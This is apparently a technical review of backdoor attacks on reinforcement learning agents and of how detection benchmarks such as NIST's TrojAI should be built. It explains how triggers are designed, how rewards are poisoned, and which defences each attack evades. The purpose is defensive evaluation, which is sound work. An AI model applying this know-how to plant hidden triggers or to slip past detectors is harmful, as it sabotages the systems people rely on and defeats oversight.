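Each wall square has one of six colours, chosen at random. The End Trigger is a particular colour pattern on nine squares at the far end of the corridor, and the Room Trigger is a pattern on three squares in the starting room. Some agents had one trigger, and others had both together. When the trigger appears, the agent should go to the wrong object.

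The networks include gated recurrent units, which carry information from one step to the next. Training took hundreds of millions of frames. Ashcraft and colleagues chose 48 agents, half clean and half trojaned, spread evenly across two network sizes and the three trigger arrangements. Reese and colleagues accept a published criticism that the original MiniGrid memory task requires the agent to change its memory only once, which makes the task a fairly weak test of memory.

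**Modified Safety Gymnasium.** A three-wheeled robot car drives to a green circle and avoids a red one while teal cubes move around. The car senses its surroundings with simulated lidar, which gives the direction and distance of each type of object. It controls the speed of two wheels continuously instead of choosing from a short list of actions.

The trigger is a pair of cubes that stay 0.5 units from the car at two fixed angles to its heading, and it makes the car drive to the red circle. Much of the training reward comes from a term that guides the car step by step:

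R = (d_goal − d′_goal) − ½ α (d_hazard − d′_hazard), with α = 1 − clip(d_hazard, 0, 1)

Here d is the current distance to the green goal or the red hazard, and d′ is the distance one step later at the car's current velocity. The first bracket rewards progress towards the goal, and the second penalises progress towards the hazard, but only within one unit of it, because α is zero further out. The poisoned version swaps the goal and the hazard in the formula, and also swaps the bonus for reaching green with the penalty for hitting red.

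Ashcraft and colleagues trained ten clean and ten trojaned agents with each of four network sizes, 80 in all. For half of the agents, the only cubes were the two that formed the trigger. The others had two extra cubes as distractions.

The table gives the success rates of the agents selected for analysis, as percentages. In triggered episodes, success means the planted behaviour.

| Environment | Clean agents, no trigger | Clean agents, trigger present | Trojaned agents, no trigger | Trojaned agents, trigger present |
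|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 98 | Not reported | 98–99 | 98 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100 | 23–25 | 100 | 93 |
| Colorful Memory | 100 | 2–5 | 100 | 100 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 99 | 3–4 | 98 | 98 |

The missing LavaWorld figure matters because multiplying every number in the observation could easily confuse a clean agent. Without testing for this, it is hard to tell how much of the triggered behaviour comes from the backdoor.

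### How often training succeeds

Most of the agents behind the success rates above had passed a selection test. For larger experiments with more triggers and settings, Ashcraft and colleagues also report the yield, which is the share of all training runs that produced a good enough agent. An agent passed if it succeeded in at least 95 per cent of episodes.

| Environment | Clean agents on the ordinary task | Trojaned agents on the ordinary task | Trojaned agents on the triggered task |
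|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 415 of 450 (92%) | 419 of 450 (93%) | 242 of 450 (54%) |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 496 of 496 (100%) | 622 of 741 (84%) | 99 of 741 (13%) |
| Colorful Memory | 90 of 180 (50%) | 310 of 360 (86%) | 242 of 360 (67%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 240 of 240 (100%) | 240 of 240 (100%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

The backdoor was harder to learn than the ordinary task in every environment except Modified Safety Gymnasium. In Randomized LavaWorld, training 100 agents with a working backdoor would take about 750 runs.

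The true yield is lower still, because a usable trojaned agent has to pass both tests and the table counts passes on each test separately. In LavaWorld, between 211 (242 + 419 − 450) and 242 agents passed both. In Randomized LavaWorld, the figures show only that at most 99 did.

It is not clear why Randomized LavaWorld was so much harder. One possible reason is that the cross is made of the same lava as the ordinary obstacles, so the network has to recognise a shape rather than an unusual value. The reward may also have contributed. According to Reese and colleagues, once the agent had seen the cross, the changed reward stayed in force until the end of the episode. These agents had no memory, so if one turned away from the cross, it saw an ordinary scene in which reaching the goal no longer earned a reward. In the clean copies, it was learning the opposite from similar scenes.

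Oddly, 86 per cent of the trojaned agents in Colorful Memory learned the ordinary task, but only half of the clean agents did. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that learning the backdoor took more training, which also improved ordinary performance. If so, the two groups differ in how long they trained as well as in whether they have a backdoor.

The agents selected for analysis differ too. In ordinary Colorful Memory episodes, the trojaned agents earned 0.97 on average and the clean ones 0.91 to 0.93. If the reward follows the LavaWorld formula with a limit of 250 steps, the trojaned agents took about 8 steps to reach the right object and the clean ones 19 to 25. A detector might separate the groups by speed without finding any trace of a backdoor. To prevent this, an evaluator can keep training the clean agents until their benign returns match those of the trojaned ones.

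### What selection does to a benchmark

Evaluators have to reject trojaned agents that don't respond to their triggers. But this leaves only the agents that were easiest to train, which may also be the easiest to detect.

The classifiers that Karra and colleagues trained give some evidence of this. The researchers planted backdoors in networks that read handwritten digits, training 15 networks for each combination of settings. The trigger was one of two small marks, a backwards lambda or a random block pattern. With half of the data poisoned and the mark always in the same place, 13 to 15 of the 15 networks passed the accuracy test. When the mark's position varied, about 2 passed with the lambda and 2 to 12 with the block pattern. An evaluator who kept every network that passed would therefore have mostly networks with a fixed mark, which Neural Cleanse flagged more often (about 20 per cent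 of them, compared with 14 per cent of those with a varying mark).

These were image classifiers, and no similar comparison exists for the four agent environments. But the same thing could easily happen in Randomized LavaWorld, where Ashcraft and colleagues tried many triggers and settings and most runs failed. If nearly all the usable agents responded to one trigger, a detector could score well by learning that trigger.

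A real attacker can also train 50 agents and upload the best one, so a benchmark full of reliable backdoors may be realistic. This is a good argument for rejecting weak agents, but it doesn't justify choosing triggers by how often they produce strong ones. An evaluator can fix the number of agents wanted for each trigger in advance and keep training until there are enough. An attacker may also be satisfied with a backdoor that works 60 per cent of the time, if one failure by the agent does enough damage.

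The filters also differed between environments. In Randomized LavaWorld, Ashcraft and colleagues kept agents with at least 90 per cent success both with and without the trigger. In Colorful Memory they required 100 per cent, and in Modified Safety Gymnasium they kept every agent. Part of the gap between 93 per cent triggered success in Randomized LavaWorld and 100 per cent in Colorful Memory therefore comes from the cut-offs. The filters could also explain any difference in a detector's performance between environments.

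The rejected models can still be useful. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* includes a public collection of models left over from TrojAI. Some were spares, and others missed the requirements for accuracy or attack success. NIST warns that they may be badly trained. They would make a poor main test set, but if each were labelled with its attack success rate, they could be used to test how well a detector handles weak backdoors.

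### Triggered episodes in which the agent never sees the trigger

In Randomized LavaWorld, an agent can reach the goal without the cross ever entering its 7-by-7 view, in which case going to the goal is correct even for a trojaned agent. Ashcraft and colleagues placed the cross in or near the agent's view to make this less likely, and their scoring accounted for whether the agent had seen the cross.

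This probably explains a strange figure in the table of success rates. Clean agents "succeeded" in 23 to 25 per cent of triggered Randomized LavaWorld episodes, but in at most 5 per cent of those in Colorful Memory and Modified Safety Gymnasium. They probably reached the goal without seeing the cross, and the scoring counted this as correct, because agents that almost never touch lava are unlikely to have stepped into the cross about a quarter of the time. The rewards roughly fit this explanation, at 0.96 and 0.91 per success for the two networks, compared with the 0.93 normally earned for reaching the goal.

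An evaluator who took the 25 per cent as an attack success rate would wrongly conclude that the cross often makes clean agents fail. The same scoring would also overstate the trojaned agents' success rate. Suppose they missed the cross in 25 of every 100 triggered episodes and all 25 counted as successes. Only 68 of their 93 successes would then come from the 75 episodes in which they saw the cross, a success rate of 91 per cent for those episodes.

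Run-time defences have the same problem. If the agent never sees the trigger, a defence that raises no alarm has not missed an attack. The evaluator should log the steps at which the trigger is inside the agent's view, and calculate attack success and missed alarms only from episodes that contain such steps. The share of triggered episodes in which the agent sees the trigger is also worth reporting, since an attacker would care about it.

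### Near misses

Trojaned Colorful Memory agents often went to the wrong object when the trigger was absent, especially if the wall colours resembled it. These agents had learned a broader trigger than their makers intended.

Ashcraft and colleagues dealt with this by changing four of the eight clean copies. In these, they randomly altered a few squares of the trigger pattern and kept the ordinary reward. This gave the agents many examples of patterns that looked like the trigger but should have no effect, which reduced the unwanted activations and improved overall performance. TrojAI similarly trained image classifiers on images with ineffective triggers so that they learned exactly which combination should cause a mistake.

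A near miss makes the labels wrong in the opposite way to an unseen trigger, because the agent shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is recorded as absent. If a run-time defence raises an alarm then, it counts as a false alarm even though the defence has detected the backdoor. Near misses also affect trigger recovery, because a search may find a pattern that works on the agent but differs from the planted one in two squares.

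A benchmark can directly measure how precise each backdoor is. For a colour trigger, the evaluator can change one square, then two, then three, and record how often the planted behaviour appears each time.

### Triggers that appear by chance

An in-distribution trigger can also appear by chance in a clean episode. In Colorful Memory, with six colours and three squares, the Room Trigger is one of 6³ = 216 equally likely patterns, so it will appear about 46 times in 10,000 clean episodes.

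The probability that n clean episodes contain no Room Trigger is (215/216)ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 150 episodes, so someone trying out a trojaned agent could set off the backdoor by accident within an afternoon. These accidental triggers also cause a problem for the 100 per cent success requirement. Over 1,000 clean episodes, an agent with a perfect Room Trigger backdoor should pick the wrong object four or five times, and a strict filter would reject it even though the backdoor was working as intended. The evaluator can prevent this by checking each clean episode for the trigger and redrawing the colours if it appears.

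The End Trigger has nine squares, which gives 6⁹ = 10,077,696 possible patterns. The chance of seeing the trigger at least once in 10,000 clean episodes is about one in a thousand. Requiring both triggers together raises the number of possible patterns to 6¹², or about 2.2 billion.

These figures assume that the agent responds only to the exact pattern. For the End Trigger, 45 patterns differ from it in one square (nine squares with five other colours each), 900 differ in two and 10,500 differ in three. If an agent responds to all of these as well as the exact pattern, 11,446 patterns set off the backdoor, and one will appear by chance about once every 880 episodes. The Room Trigger has 15 patterns that differ in one square. An agent that also responds to those would misbehave in 16 of every 216 clean episodes, or 7 per cent. Near-trigger training therefore does much more to prevent accidental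 activation than the size of the pattern might suggest.

| Trigger | Patterns that set it off | Expected activations in 10,000 clean episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Room, exact | 1 of 216 | 46 |
| Room, up to one square different | 16 of 216 | 741 |
| End, exact | 1 of 10,077,696 | 0.001 |
| End, up to two squares different | 946 of 10,077,696 | 0.9 |
| End, up to three squares different | 11,446 of 10,077,696 | 11 |

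A similar estimate is possible for Randomized LavaWorld. MiniGrid, the software it is built on, normally counts the outer wall as part of the grid, which leaves 81 squares, or 79 without the start and the goal. The cross fits in 49 places. The chance that ten random lava squares cover all five squares of one particular cross is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (79 × 78 × 77 × 76 × 75) ≈ 0.000011

and multiplying by 49 gives 0.00055, or about five crosses in 10,000 episodes. This slightly simplifies matters, because the environment rejects layouts with no path to the goal.

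The arrow is far more common. The chance that three particular squares all contain lava is (10 × 9 × 8)/(79 × 78 × 77), or 0.0015, and an arrow pointing in a given direction fits in roughly 50 places. If the lava on neighbouring squares makes no difference, an episode contains on average about 0.08 arrows pointing in one direction and 0.3 across all four. An agent trained to react to arrows in any direction would often meet one in a clean copy, where stepping into it earns nothing. This contradictory training may account for some of the failed runs in Randomized LavaWorld, but this is only a guess because the published yields do not separate the triggers.

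### When a moving trigger counts as in-distribution

Ashcraft and Karra's definition works well for a single observation in a grid world. The cross is in-distribution because the environment can produce it, and the altered numbers in LavaWorld are out-of-distribution because the environment can't produce them. The definition is less clear when an observation looks normal but the environment can't produce it, or the reverse, and when the trigger takes several steps.

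*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* uses the term "in-distribution" more loosely. Its Breakout trigger was a missing brick. Bricks routinely disappear in Breakout, so the screen looks ordinary, but the game's mechanics could not have removed that particular brick. Vyas and colleagues call the trigger in-distribution because it looks plausible, whereas by Ashcraft and Karra's definition it is out-of-distribution because the game never produces that screen. A defence that looks for strange pixels might well miss the trigger, but an attacker would still need access to the agent's input to use it.

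The cubes in Modified Safety Gymnasium raise a different problem. Two wandering cubes could easily be at the right distance and angles for a moment, so a single lidar reading could contain the trigger. But they may not be able to keep those positions relative to the car as it drives and turns. Ashcraft and colleagues argue that the trigger is in-distribution if the whole sequence has a probability above zero. They are unsure about the case where each reading is possible but the sequence is not. They add that this question does not affect their experiments, because their agents have no memory and respond to one reading at a time.

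That answer is reasonable for the agent, but a defence may use more than one reading. A run-time monitor that stores the last 50 steps could detect that two cubes stay in exactly the same positions relative to the car, while one that checks each reading separately would probably detect nothing unusual. The same trigger can therefore be in-distribution for one defence and out-of-distribution for another.

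A probability above zero is also a very weak requirement. If the cubes' movements are random enough, almost any short sequence is possible in principle, including one that would never happen in the simulator's lifetime. For continuous positions, the probability of any exact arrangement is zero, so the definition needs a tolerance to be usable.

Reporting how often the trigger occurs would be more useful. The evaluator can choose a tolerance, such as 0.05 units and 5 degrees, run 10,000 clean episodes, and count how many contain a matching reading and how many contain a match that lasts for a set time, such as 20 steps. If no episode contains a match, the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 episodes with 95 per cent confidence. The tolerance should depend on what sets off the backdoor, which the evaluator can find by gradually moving the cubes out of position until the car drives towards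 the green circle again.

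## What attack studies show about the triggers and environments to cover

Ashcraft and colleagues planted all their backdoors by changing the reward in poisoned copies of the environment. Other researchers have hidden triggers in an opponent's movements, planted backdoors without touching the reward, and altered networks that were already trained. A benchmark that leaves one of these out can't show whether a defence would catch it.

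Published attacks differ in the form of the trigger, the behaviour it sets off, how the backdoor enters the agent, and the environment.

### The form of the trigger

The grey square in TrojDRL is a fixed patch on an image, and many later attacks use similar patches. But many agents do not receive images. In Hopper, a one-legged robot learns to move forward using a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, so a trigger can be a particular value of one of those numbers.

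In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate which state variable most influences the agent's actions, then search that variable's permitted range for the value that best produces the target action. They score each attack from 0 to 1 by combining its success rate with the agent's ordinary performance. In Hopper, the value found by this search scored 0.98, the variable's highest observed value scored 0.41, and a random value scored 0.16. Changing every variable at once did no better than changing one.

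Li and colleagues then tried two defences in Hopper and three other tasks. Neural Cleanse found none of the triggers, and the projection defence by Bharti and colleagues lowered the combined score by less than 6 per cent. The second result is not very surprising, because in a task with only a few state variables, all of them probably vary in normal play, so there may be nothing outside the clean space for the projection to remove. A benchmark of only Atari agents would not reveal this problem.

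An attacker who uses either kind of trigger must be able to alter the agent's input. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement by using an action of the agent's opponent as the trigger. The experiments used four two-player games with simulated ants and humanoids, including a race and a sumo match. The opponent sets off the backdoor by standing still. The agent's network has a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information between time steps, so the agent can go on misbehaving after the opponent starts to move again.

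The trigger lowered the agent's win rate by 17 to 37 per cent but raised its loss rate by only 4 to 33 per cent, because some games it would have won ended in ties. An evaluator who counted only losses would underestimate the backdoor's effect.

An opponent standing still is a difficult trigger for some defences to handle. PolicyCleanse, for example, uses runs with an inactive opponent as the baseline for judging an ant agent's losses, so every baseline run would contain the trigger.

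A trigger can also be a sequence in the agent's own observations, such as the patches in four successive corners that Yu and colleagues used to test BehaviorGuard. This only partly tests whether a defence can detect patterns that unfold over time, because each frame contains a visible patch that a frame-by-frame defence might catch. When the trigger is an opponent's movements, every frame can look normal.

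### The planted behaviour

Most attacks make the agent take one particular action. This is easy to score, since the evaluator only has to check whether the agent took it, but the score is a poor measure of how much damage the attack does.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, planted backdoors in six environments. In a Bitcoin trading task, the target action is to bet everything on a fall in the price. The agent can reverse this the next day, so it risks only one day's price change. In a motorway task, the target action is to merge right, which can cause an immediate crash. An attack success rate of 100 per cent can therefore correspond to very different amounts of harm in the two tasks.

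Rathbun and colleagues also measured attack success without letting the agent act on the trigger. They recorded a normal episode, added the trigger to each observation, and calculated how likely the agent was to choose the target action. This is a reasonable test of whether the backdoor exists, but to measure the damage, an evaluator has to run episodes in which the agent's triggered actions take effect.

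The untargeted agents in TrojDRL act roughly at random when triggered. Other agents pursue the wrong goal, like the robot car that drives to the red circle. Rathbun and colleagues also describe a 2023 attack by Zheng and colleagues that makes one member of a cooperating team move towards a state the attacker chose. An agent like this may still move competently, so a monitor that looks for clumsy or unusual actions could miss it.

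Backdoors also differ in how quickly they do harm. Wang and colleagues wanted their agents to lose quickly after the trigger, because an LSTM's memory of it fades. Standing still was too slow. In the race between ants, a motionless agent blocks its opponent's path and delays its own defeat. They trained a separate policy to lose as quickly as possible, which took 12 to 51 per cent fewer steps than standing still. They then trained the final agent to imitate both this policy and a winning one.

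Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, planted a much briefer behaviour, in which the agent makes four bad moves after each trigger and then returns to normal play. In Atari Boxing, one agent's average return fell from 82.6 to 75.1 when the opponent spent 5 per cent of its time on trigger moves, and to 13.1 at 30 per cent. A defence that relies on a collapse in reward would struggle to detect an attacker who settled for the smaller loss.

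### How the backdoor gets in

In TrojDRL and SleeperNets, the attacker changes the observations and rewards the agent learns from. This requires access to the victim's training process, and someone with that much access could do a lot of other damage.

Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has much less access. Developers often train an agent against ready-made opponents, and an attacker could control one of them. The malicious opponent occasionally makes the trigger moves. If the agent responds as the attacker wants, the opponent plays badly for a while and lets the agent score. The opponent never tampers with the agent's observations, rewards or weights.

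Liu and colleagues report that this attack poisons 3 per cent of the training experience, activates over 90 per cent of triggered actions and cuts the victim's return by over 80 per cent. These figures describe the best of 12 combinations of game, training method and network, an LSTM agent trained on Boxing with PPO, whose trigger worked 91 per cent of the time. In the other 11 combinations, the trigger worked between 31 and 87 per cent of the time. The backdoors were also hard to remove. In the game Surround, another 128,000 training steps against normal players lowered one agent's trigger success only from 83 to 70 per cent.

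An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the simulator. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, point out that robotics simulators often receive actions and return states, while the user's own code calculates the reward, so a malicious simulator can neither see nor change the reward. Their attack, Daze, instead punishes the agent for ignoring the trigger. If the agent does not take the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a few steps, which usually lowers its return. The agent avoids this by taking the target action.

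Rathbun and colleagues transferred agents trained this way to two real robots and showed that the backdoors can still work on hardware. One, a wheeled robot that had learned to cross a junction safely, accelerated into another robot when it saw the trigger. The other, which was carrying a ball to a table, turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The attack success rates of 92 and 93 per cent for these two tasks come from simulation.

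The Daze paper argues that no existing defence applies directly to its attack, because BIRD and the projection defence need a clean environment for comparison and here the environment is malicious. This is true for a user who has only the altered simulator, but someone with a second, independent simulator could still run both defences. A benchmark should therefore state which simulator the defender gets.

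An attacker can also add a backdoor after training. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), two defences that cleaned TrojDRL's agents in three Atari games failed against one such attack.

### Why a fixed reward can fail

When the trigger is present, TrojDRL gives the agent a fixed reward of +c for the target action and −c for any other. Rathbun and colleagues prove that no value of c works in every decision process.

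Suppose the trigger is present at the start of a task. The target action ends the episode. The alternative leads to a state where the episode continues forever, the trigger is always present, and the agent can take the target action at every step. The environment pays no reward of its own. The two choices at the start are then worth

target action: c

alternative: −c + γc + γ²c + … = −c + γc/(1 − γ)

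With γ = 0.9 and c = 10, the target action is worth 10 and the alternative is worth −10 + 90 = 80. The agent does best by ignoring the trigger once and collecting the attacker's rewards later. Raising c to 100 changes the values to 100 and 800, so a larger reward doesn't help the attacker. The alternative is better whenever γ > 2/3. Rathbun and colleagues put the threshold at 1/2 because their sum doesn't discount the first later reward, but the conclusion is the same.

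The example is extreme because the trigger never goes away. If it appears in only a share β of later steps, the alternative is worth −c + βγc/(1 − γ), and the threshold rises to 2/(2 + β). For γ = 0.99 to exceed this threshold, the trigger would have to appear in more than 2 per cent of steps. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea poisoned at most 0.5 per cent of steps in their main comparison of attacks.

The environment's own rewards are probably a more common obstacle. Suppose the alternative leads to a state that gives 1 point per step, and ignore any later triggers. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total of those points is 99, so the attacker needs c > −c + 99, or c above 49.5. If the state gives 0.1 points per step, c only has to be above 4.95, so the reward the attacker needs depends on the task.

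Making c very large can spoil the agent's ordinary behaviour. In a second example, the agent can take a short or a long route to its goal. The trigger sometimes appears along the way and gives a reward of +c. The long route offers more chances to receive this reward, so the agent learns to take it even when no trigger is present. Something similar may have happened in a car racing game. When Rathbun, Amato and Oprea doubled c for a version of TrojDRL, attack success rose from 18 to 73 per cent, but the agent's ordinary return fell from 96 to 27 per cent of a clean agent's.

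SleeperNets adjusts the poisoned reward using what happens in each episode. Once an episode is over, the attacker estimates how much reward followed each triggered step and subtracts that amount from the step's reward. In the idealised version, a triggered step is worth exactly 1 if the agent takes the target action and 0 otherwise, whatever happens next. A second correction keeps the values of ordinary states unchanged. An optimal policy for the poisoned task must then take the target action on triggered steps and also be optimal for the original task.

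Rathbun and colleagues tested this in six environments against two fixed-reward attacks, TrojDRL and BadRL. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Environment | What the agent observes | TrojDRL | BadRL | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Images | 99.8 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Q*bert | Images | 98.4 | 47.2 | 100 |
| Car Racing | Images | 73.0 | 44.1 | 100 |
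| Highway Merge | Images | 57.2 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Safety Car | Lidar and the car's own motion | 86.7 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Bitcoin trading | Prices and volume | 97.5 | 38.8 | 100 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks, because Rathbun, Amato and Oprea used the version of TrojDRL that cannot override the agent's actions during training, and gave BadRL a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one. Even so, testing TrojDRL only in Breakout would have badly overestimated how well it works in the motorway environment.

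The averages also hide failed runs. TrojDRL's result in Car Racing has a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, the spread that two runs at 100 per cent and one at 19 would produce. The evaluator therefore has to check each agent.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) shows that clipping rewards to a narrow range, as many training programs do, can defeat both attacks that use fixed rewards and those that adjust them, such as SleeperNets. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, an attacker can give a reward of at most 1 for a target action that ends the episode, while an alternative that leads to 1 point per step has a discounted return of 99 at γ = 0.99. The paper's attack, Q-Incept, stays within the reward limits and instead alters the recorded actions so that the target action appears to have led to good results.

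Reward clipping in the training code therefore affects which backdoors a benchmark can contain, so evaluators should record whether it is used. Clipping also removes out-of-range rewards that would reveal an attack. Without it, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards between −5 and +6 in Q*bert, where the real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so anyone who looked at the training data could have spotted the attacks.

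The attacker's choice of reward could also matter for BIRD, which looks for a change to the observation that raises the reward predicted by the value network. This suits an attack that gives a large bonus for misbehaving. In the idealised version of SleeperNets, a triggered state has a value of at most 1, which may be far less than the value of an ordinary state. A value network that had learned this correctly would predict less reward when the trigger appeared, which is the opposite of the effect BIRD searches for.

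### The same attack in different environments

Li and colleagues provide the widest comparison, running six attacks on nine tasks with three training methods (PPO, TRPO and A2C). With PPO, the TrojDRL attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and 34 per cent of the time on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. With A2C, its success rate on LunarLander was 4 per cent, so both the task and the training method affected the results.

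An attack with in-distribution triggers varied even more. With PPO, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time on Cartpole, 81 per cent on LunarLander and 0.03 per cent on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot on rough ground. The optimised attack did better overall, but its success still fell to 54 per cent with A2C on LunarLander. (Some of the combined scores in this comparison are higher than their formula allows, so the separate success rates are safer to use.)

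The type of action matters too. An Atari agent picks from a short list, while a robot may have to choose the force at each joint from a continuous range. For continuous actions, Rathbun and colleagues count a triggered action as successful if every part of it is within 0.2 of the target. They extended TrojDRL and SleeperNets to these tasks and compared them with Daze on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

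| Attack | Four Atari games | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 88–99% | 20% | 26% | 66% |
| SleeperNets | 100% | 3% | 8% | 0% |
| Daze | 98–100% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

SleeperNets went from perfect to almost useless, so a benchmark that reuses an Atari attack on a robot cannot assume that the attack has implanted a backdoor. Reward poisoning might still work on robots, since Rathbun and colleagues built the continuous versions of the older attacks themselves and suggest that a better extension might succeed.

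Memory made a large difference in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. In Boxing with PPO, the trigger worked 91 per cent of the time on an agent with an LSTM and 35 per cent on one without. Both kinds of agent received the last ten frames at once, so even the agent without an LSTM could see all four trigger moves and the four responses. Liu and colleagues think the LSTM helped the agent link its response to later rewards.

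In a four-player version of Pong, trigger success was about 42 per cent whether the attacker was an opponent or a teammate. In Simple Push, a two-player game with continuous actions, it was 78 per cent, but the agent's ordinary return fell from −24.4 to −42.7. Simple Push would therefore be a poor choice for a benchmark, even though the trigger worked.

Some trigger sequences were much easier to plant than others. In Pong, when the planted response was three moves down, a trigger of three moves up worked 65 per cent of the time, while a trigger of two moves up and one down worked only 15 per cent of the time. A benchmark that kept only the strong backdoors would therefore contain mostly repetitive triggers.

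An evaluator therefore has to measure attack success and benign return for each agent in each environment. Otherwise, if a detector clears an agent whose trigger works 4 per cent of the time, the benchmark will record a missed backdoor even though the agent barely has one.

### Which trigger tests which assumption

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and static. The projection defence examines one observation at a time. Chen, Chin and colleagues note that earlier defences that don't retrain the agent mostly address one-step triggers. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse look for a loss of reward, which works best when the backdoor does harm quickly.

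The table lists the assumption that each trigger tests. A fixed patch satisfies the first three assumptions, so it is useful as a baseline but tests none of them.

| Trigger | Assumption it tests | Defences that rely on the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (TrojDRL) | None; serves as a baseline | — |
| A change to every number in the observation (LavaWorld) | The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse |
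| Patches in successive corners (BehaviorGuard's test) | The trigger is static | Neural Cleanse |
| An opponent standing still (BackdooRL) | The trigger is visible in one frame | Neural Cleanse, projection |
| An opponent's moves that cause four bad actions (*Fox in the Henhouse*) | The backdoor is quickly harmful | PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse |
| A missing brick, or an optimised value of one state variable (TooBadRL) | The trigger lies outside the space of normal observations | Projection |

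Many Atari agents receive several recent frames stacked together, so a short trigger sequence can fit inside a single input. A defence that examines the whole stack may therefore detect a trigger that no single frame reveals. To test memory, the trigger has to last longer than the stack or end well before the misbehaviour starts.

Whether the assumption of quick harm holds depends more on the planted behaviour than on the trigger. Chen, Chin and colleagues say a defender can replace the reward in the search with another sign of trouble, such as the robot falling over. This makes the method more flexible, but the defender has to know in advance what the harm will look like.

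### Which differences change a defence's result

An attack study can show that a backdoor is harder to plant in one setting than in another, but this does not mean the backdoor is harder to detect there. The best evidence on detection comes from running the same defence on agents that differ in only one respect.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* reports results for a projection defence in Breakout against two triggers, with the rest of the backdoor built in the same way. The defence failed when the trigger was a missing brick, but when it was a simple patch, the defence brought the agent's score above its level in the clean game.

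Chen, Chin and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse on agents that control a simulated mobile network, varying how reliably the trigger worked. PolicyCleanse found a trigger on 95 per cent of seeds when the backdoor responded almost every time, 48 per cent when it responded moderately often and 12 per cent when it rarely responded. Plan2Cleanse found one on 94, 91 and 74 per cent of seeds, respectively. A benchmark with only strong backdoors would have missed the difference between the two methods.

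| Difference between agents | Effect on defences | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patch or missing brick | Shown | Projection worked on the patch and failed on the brick |
| Targeted or random actions | Shown, on few agents | Neural Cleanse recovered a recognisable trigger only for the targeted agent |
| Reliable or unreliable trigger | Shown | PolicyCleanse fell from 95 to 12 per cent |
| Ant or humanoid body | Shown | Random search found triggers on 59 per cent of seeds for ants and 3 per cent for humanoids |
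| Backdoor added during or after training | Shown, cause unclear | Two defences cleaned TrojDRL's agents but not those altered after training |
| Hand-picked or optimised trigger | Presumed | Two defences did badly on optimised triggers, but in tasks that may not suit them anyway |
| Fixed or adjusted rewards | Presumed | BIRD's reliance on predicted reward |
| Supplied opponent or altered simulator | Presumed | Defences may have no clean environment to use |
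| Wrong goal or slow loss of return | Presumed | Several defences look for odd actions or a large loss |
| Memory, type of action, number of agents | Presumed | Large effects on attack success |

The presumed effects are plausible, and some would be easy to check. To test whether memory matters, for example, an evaluator could train agents with and without an LSTM on the same game and trigger, then run the same detector on both groups. The two groups would need similar attack success rates. Otherwise, a lower detection score for the agents without an LSTM might only mean that their backdoors were weaker, as they were in Boxing.

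## Detection competitions on hidden agents

Researchers who propose a detector usually test it on trojaned agents they trained themselves. In TrojAI, research teams, most of them under contract, wrote the detectors, while a separate evaluation team from NIST and its partners trained the models and hid most of them. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models across all the rounds, about half of them trojaned. Only 1,912 were reinforcement learning agents, from four rounds: LavaWorld, Randomized LavaWorld, Colorful Memory and Modified Safety Gymnasium.

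### How a round worked

The evaluation team divided the models for a detection round into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training set with labels for entrants to build detectors from. The test set stayed on a NIST server and determined the scores on the public leaderboard. Entrants could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so an entrant who kept only the changes that raised the test score could gradually fit a detector to the test models without seeing them. The team kept back the holdout set because such a detector would do noticeably worse on it.

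Entrants packed each detector into a container, a single file that includes all the software it needs, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's system ran the container on the hidden models in a virtual machine with no network connection, then posted the scores. The test models were kept hidden because the programme wanted detectors that work automatically, and people could have examined released models by hand. This caused entrants a lot of software trouble that sending out the models without labels would have avoided. For official results, the container also had to be able to retrain its detector on a new set of similar models.

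Training sets shrank as the programme went on. The first image rounds came with about 1,000 labelled models each. A language-model round in 2024 came with 12. In some rounds, entrants got one clean model and one trojaned model. Reese and colleagues wanted to push entrants towards general methods that need little adjustment to a new task, since a real user may have few labelled examples.

The agent rounds ended up with 238 training agents for LavaWorld, 222 for Randomized LavaWorld, 48 for Colorful Memory and 80 for Modified Safety Gymnasium. But Majurski (2023), in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, told entrants that Randomized LavaWorld would start with one example agent and that more would follow once scores stopped improving. Early and late entries in that round may therefore have had very different amounts of training data.

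Hidden labels can also be wrong. In an early image round, NIST warned entrants that four models labelled as trojaned, two of them in the test set, had no trigger because of a software bug. If a test set has 50 models labelled as trojaned, two such errors lower the expected ROC-AUC of a perfect detector to 0.98, because it ranks those two at random among the clean models.

### Scores on the hidden agents

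The evaluation team later analysed the better detectors from three of the agent rounds. The table gives their average scores on the test sets.

| Round | Test agents | Detectors (teams) | Mean ROC-AUC | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 296 | 19 (5) | 0.989 | 0.300 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 17 (5) | 0.947 | 0.391 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 8 (4) | 0.950 | 0.294 |

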